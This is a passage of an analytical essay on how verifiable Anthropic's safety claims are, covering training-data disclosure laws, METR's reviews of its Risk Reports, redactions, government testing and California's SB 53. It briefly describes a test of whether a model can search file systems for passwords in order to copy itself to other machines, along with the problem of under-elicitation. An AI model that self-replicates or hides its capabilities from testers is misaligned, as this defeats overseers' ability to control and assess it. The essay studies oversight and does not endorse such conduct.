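California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made some disclosure of training data mandatory. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, developers of generative AI available to Californians must post summaries of their training datasets on their own websites, covering the datasets' sources, the types of data they contain, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must update the summaries after substantially changing a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published documents under the law.

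The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, following a template from the EU's AI Office. The requirement took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Anthropic has signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act, but companies that haven't signed must publish the summary too. Anthropic's training data summary for Claude Opus 5 is the kind of document the act requires.

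Wan and colleagues expected the European rule to raise scores in later editions, and they matched their indicators on data to the template. Anthropic's gain could be small, because a summary that names broad categories of data would still not identify the five largest sources of each type. The AI Accountability Lab is right to score completeness separately from clarity, since a company can write clearly under every heading of a form and still leave out most of what a reader needs.

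AlgeriaTech makes the broader criticism that the legal duties arrived just as companies were disclosing less and putting fewer numbers in their safety documents. The point about numbers applies only loosely to Anthropic, since some of the hub's entries give detailed safety results. The new laws have changed little about what the public learns about compute. A summary of training data need not say how many operations training used, and Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act in general requires little public disclosure from model developers. Anthropic can therefore comply with these training-data rules and still publish nothing that would earn it a point on compute.

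## Checking the evidence behind the safety claims

A company can answer every question on a checklist and still be wrong about how dangerous its models are. Outsiders can only judge this if they can see how the company tested its models and whether the results support its conclusions. Most criticism of Anthropic's evidence is about its system cards and Risk Reports, not the hub itself.

### AI Lab Watch's requests

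Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch made about twenty requests of Anthropic in *Asks for Anthropic*, which appears to date from mid-2024. The hub did not exist yet, so the list is about Anthropic's practices in general. Stein-Perlman considered Anthropic the best of the leading AI companies on safety and wrote to it because it seemed the most likely to listen.

Several of the requests would have made Anthropic's claims easier to check. Stein-Perlman wanted the company to give auditors such as METR and the British and American government institutes good access to models before release, and to let them publish their findings. Stein-Perlman also wanted Anthropic to publish the private security reports listed on its Trust Center, with redactions where necessary, and to give detailed updates on its risk assessments at least every quarter or so. The Risk Reports now partly meet that last request.

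Stein-Perlman also complained about elicitation, the work testers do to get a model to perform as well as it can. They can give it tools, write better prompts, allow many attempts, or use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic's elicitation was rather poor, as the company had acknowledged, and that Anthropic published too little for outsiders to judge how poor.

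In the discussion below the list, a commenter, Adam Scholl, mentioned that testers may check whether a model can search a file system for passwords, because it might need that skill to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Suppose a company publishes a failure on this test and concludes that the model can't replicate itself. The company would also need evidence that the model failed because it lacked the ability. If the model finds the passwords in one attempt out of ten, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but someone who lets it try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success (assuming the attempts are independent). Readers who see only the result can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or was tested too few times. Scholl's own objection was that such tests measure distant stand-ins for the real danger, so even a well-run test leaves some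 doubt about that danger.

Stein-Perlman's demands on compute were weaker than those in the checklists. Most of Stein-Perlman's peers thought Anthropic should publish each model's training compute and parameter count, but Stein-Perlman was "agnostic". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee who replied, strongly supported keeping information about pretraining private and had never seen a compelling argument that publishing it would make AI safer.

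Hatfield-Dodds also replied that AI safety had no auditors or audit standards yet. He asked how Anthropic would choose between organisations if dozens wanted the job, how much access they would get, and who would decide what they could say about the results. These were fair questions in 2024, but Anthropic could start to answer them by trying outside review, as it has since done with METR.

### Who reviews the Risk Reports

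On the hub, Anthropic describes Risk Reports as "subject to review by independent external parties", but readers can't tell from this whether anyone has reviewed a particular report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of Anthropic's directors, had the power to request an outside review of that edition but had not done so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does contain a review of its misalignment assessment, but the review is by Claude, Anthropic's own model, so it is not independent.

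METR has reviewed parts of the reports, sometimes unfavourably. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's claims about automated R&D, the risk that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people in the company used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

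The February report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and monitoring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the evaluators had seen some of this material through other work with the company. They did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

METR's later reviews differed widely in how much it could see and how free it was to publish.

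| METR's work | What it was based on | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, before release (September 2026) | Mainly information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment section of the August Risk Report (October 2026) | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
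| Acceleration of AI research, and the automated R&D section of the August Risk Report (November 2026) | Eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data, plus the private version of the report | Could redact any non-public information |

METR (2026) discloses the limits of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation at the top of its summary, which also appeared in Anthropic's system card. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, likewise call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, reviewers who rely only on a company's own report can find bad reasoning but would probably miss a false measurement.

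### METR's November assessment

The November work went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

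METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

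An outsider can repeat only part of this analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was one jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and no lasting change in pace. Unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to defend, but only Anthropic and the people it gives access to can measure them.

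### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public August Risk Report with the private version and found a difference that no reader of the hub could have noticed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two.

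METR worked out from the private figures that the speed-up was 1.97 by one leading indicator. It thought describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. That is right, because the public wording would also be true of a speed-up of 1.2, and readers could not tell how close to two Anthropic thought it was. But the wording was not false, because the private estimate was below two.

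In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low. But METR questioned Anthropic's judgement about its formal early warning threshold, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not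 discuss.

The table helps readers see where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. This requires a lot of trust, because METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Outside experts who might interpret the evidence differently can't see it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but thought them worth accepting if the alternative was no report.

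Anthropic had explained its general approach three weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Instead, it would give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish reasoned conclusions. Besides METR and Accenture, it named SecureBio as an evaluator.

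The new terms look better than the ones METR had worked under. According to a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

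The November assessment doesn't show how well these terms work, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. METR had started the assessment two months before the announcement, which may explain why the terms differed. The amount of evidence Anthropic leaves in the next report will be a better test.

In late November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the redacted material, even with the committee. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White added, calling it a trade-off that the company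 continued to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason to keep something from the public does not justify keeping it from a committee that would hold it in confidence. This is a strong reply to Anthropic's stated concern about helping competitors. Anthropic could still object that every extra copy makes a leak more likely, but White did not make that argument in the letter.

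### Certificates and attestations

The hub also mentions more conventional checks, including Anthropic's certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic says such certifications "provide independent validation of our risk frameworks".

That wording could mislead readers. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, like the better-known ones for quality and information security. An auditor checks that an organisation has AI policies, names people responsible for them, assesses risks, and reviews and corrects its own work. The standard doesn't set the capability level at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and the auditor doesn't rerun the company's tests for biological weapons risks. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate and still set its capability thresholds in the wrong place.

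The attestations on the Trust Center are independent assessments of how well Anthropic's cybersecurity measures work. They matter for safety because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of Anthropic's safeguards. But they don't cover the figures on the hub. An assessor might confirm that only authorised staff can open the enforcement records without counting the bans in them. To audit the total of 11.4 million, someone would have to start from a definition of a ban, recount the records for the six months and examine a sample by hand. Doing the same for the child safety reports would presumably explain the missing 254.

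### Government testing

Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on the hub's commitments page as organisations that have tested its models. It doesn't say there which models each one tested or what they found, so readers can't tell from the page whether a given model went through government testing. The two organisations have sometimes published results themselves, including a joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024.

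This became important in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the British institute had no part in evaluating an Anthropic model before release. Ruberry reported fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of advanced AI. METR did examine Mythos 5.1 before release, but it relied mostly on what Anthropic told it.

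Anthropic may not have been free to make its own decision on Mythos 5.1. On 25 September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the American government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until it had reviewed them. The Trump administration reversed this in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relayed a Telegraph story. Britain's AI minister then said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). None of these reports establishes that the American request caused Anthropic's decision, but the timing makes it plausible.

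By December the British government was describing the arrangement as normal again. In *USA: Anthropic* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written parliamentary question and its answer, the minister says that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", but names no models and gives no results. The episode shows that this kind of check is fragile, because companies and governments have to agree to it each time.

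### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 prohibits some dishonesty about AI safety but doesn't require anyone to check for it. The law resembles a proposal Anthropic published in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a few months before the law passed.

| | Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Only the largest, with example cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly R&D or capital spending | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million |
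| Safety framework | Public, with redactions allowed; the company certifies its own compliance | Public, with redactions allowed; the company must follow it |
| Report on each model | A system card | A transparency report, which for large developers includes the role of outside evaluators |
| False statements | Illegal to lie about compliance with the framework | Illegal to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or (for large developers) about compliance; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
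| Whistleblowers | Existing protections would apply, because lying would break the law | New protections for staff who work on these risks, and an anonymous reporting channel at large developers |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |

Anthropic argued in 2025 that rigid standards would be counterproductive because methods of evaluating models go out of date within months. That is a reasonable objection to writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one to audits, since an auditor could check whether a company ran whatever tests it said it ran. Anthropic's position has since changed, and in the October 2026 announcement about evaluators, it said it had signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, though this is another voluntary commitment.

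Without an audit, SB 53 depends largely on employees to expose false statements. Someone who works on a risk assessment can see both the private estimate and the public sentence, and the law protects them from retaliation for reporting a violation. That protection could deter an outright lie, but it is less useful against a statement like "not yet by a factor of 2", because the law exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. With a central estimate just below two, Anthropic would have a good defence even if a court found the wording misleading.

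SB 53 also does not cover much of the hub. It is about catastrophic risk, so its ban on false statements would not ordinarily apply to the numbers of banned accounts or successful appeals. The law would not force Anthropic to publish the evidence the company removed from METR's assessment either. Companies may redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.
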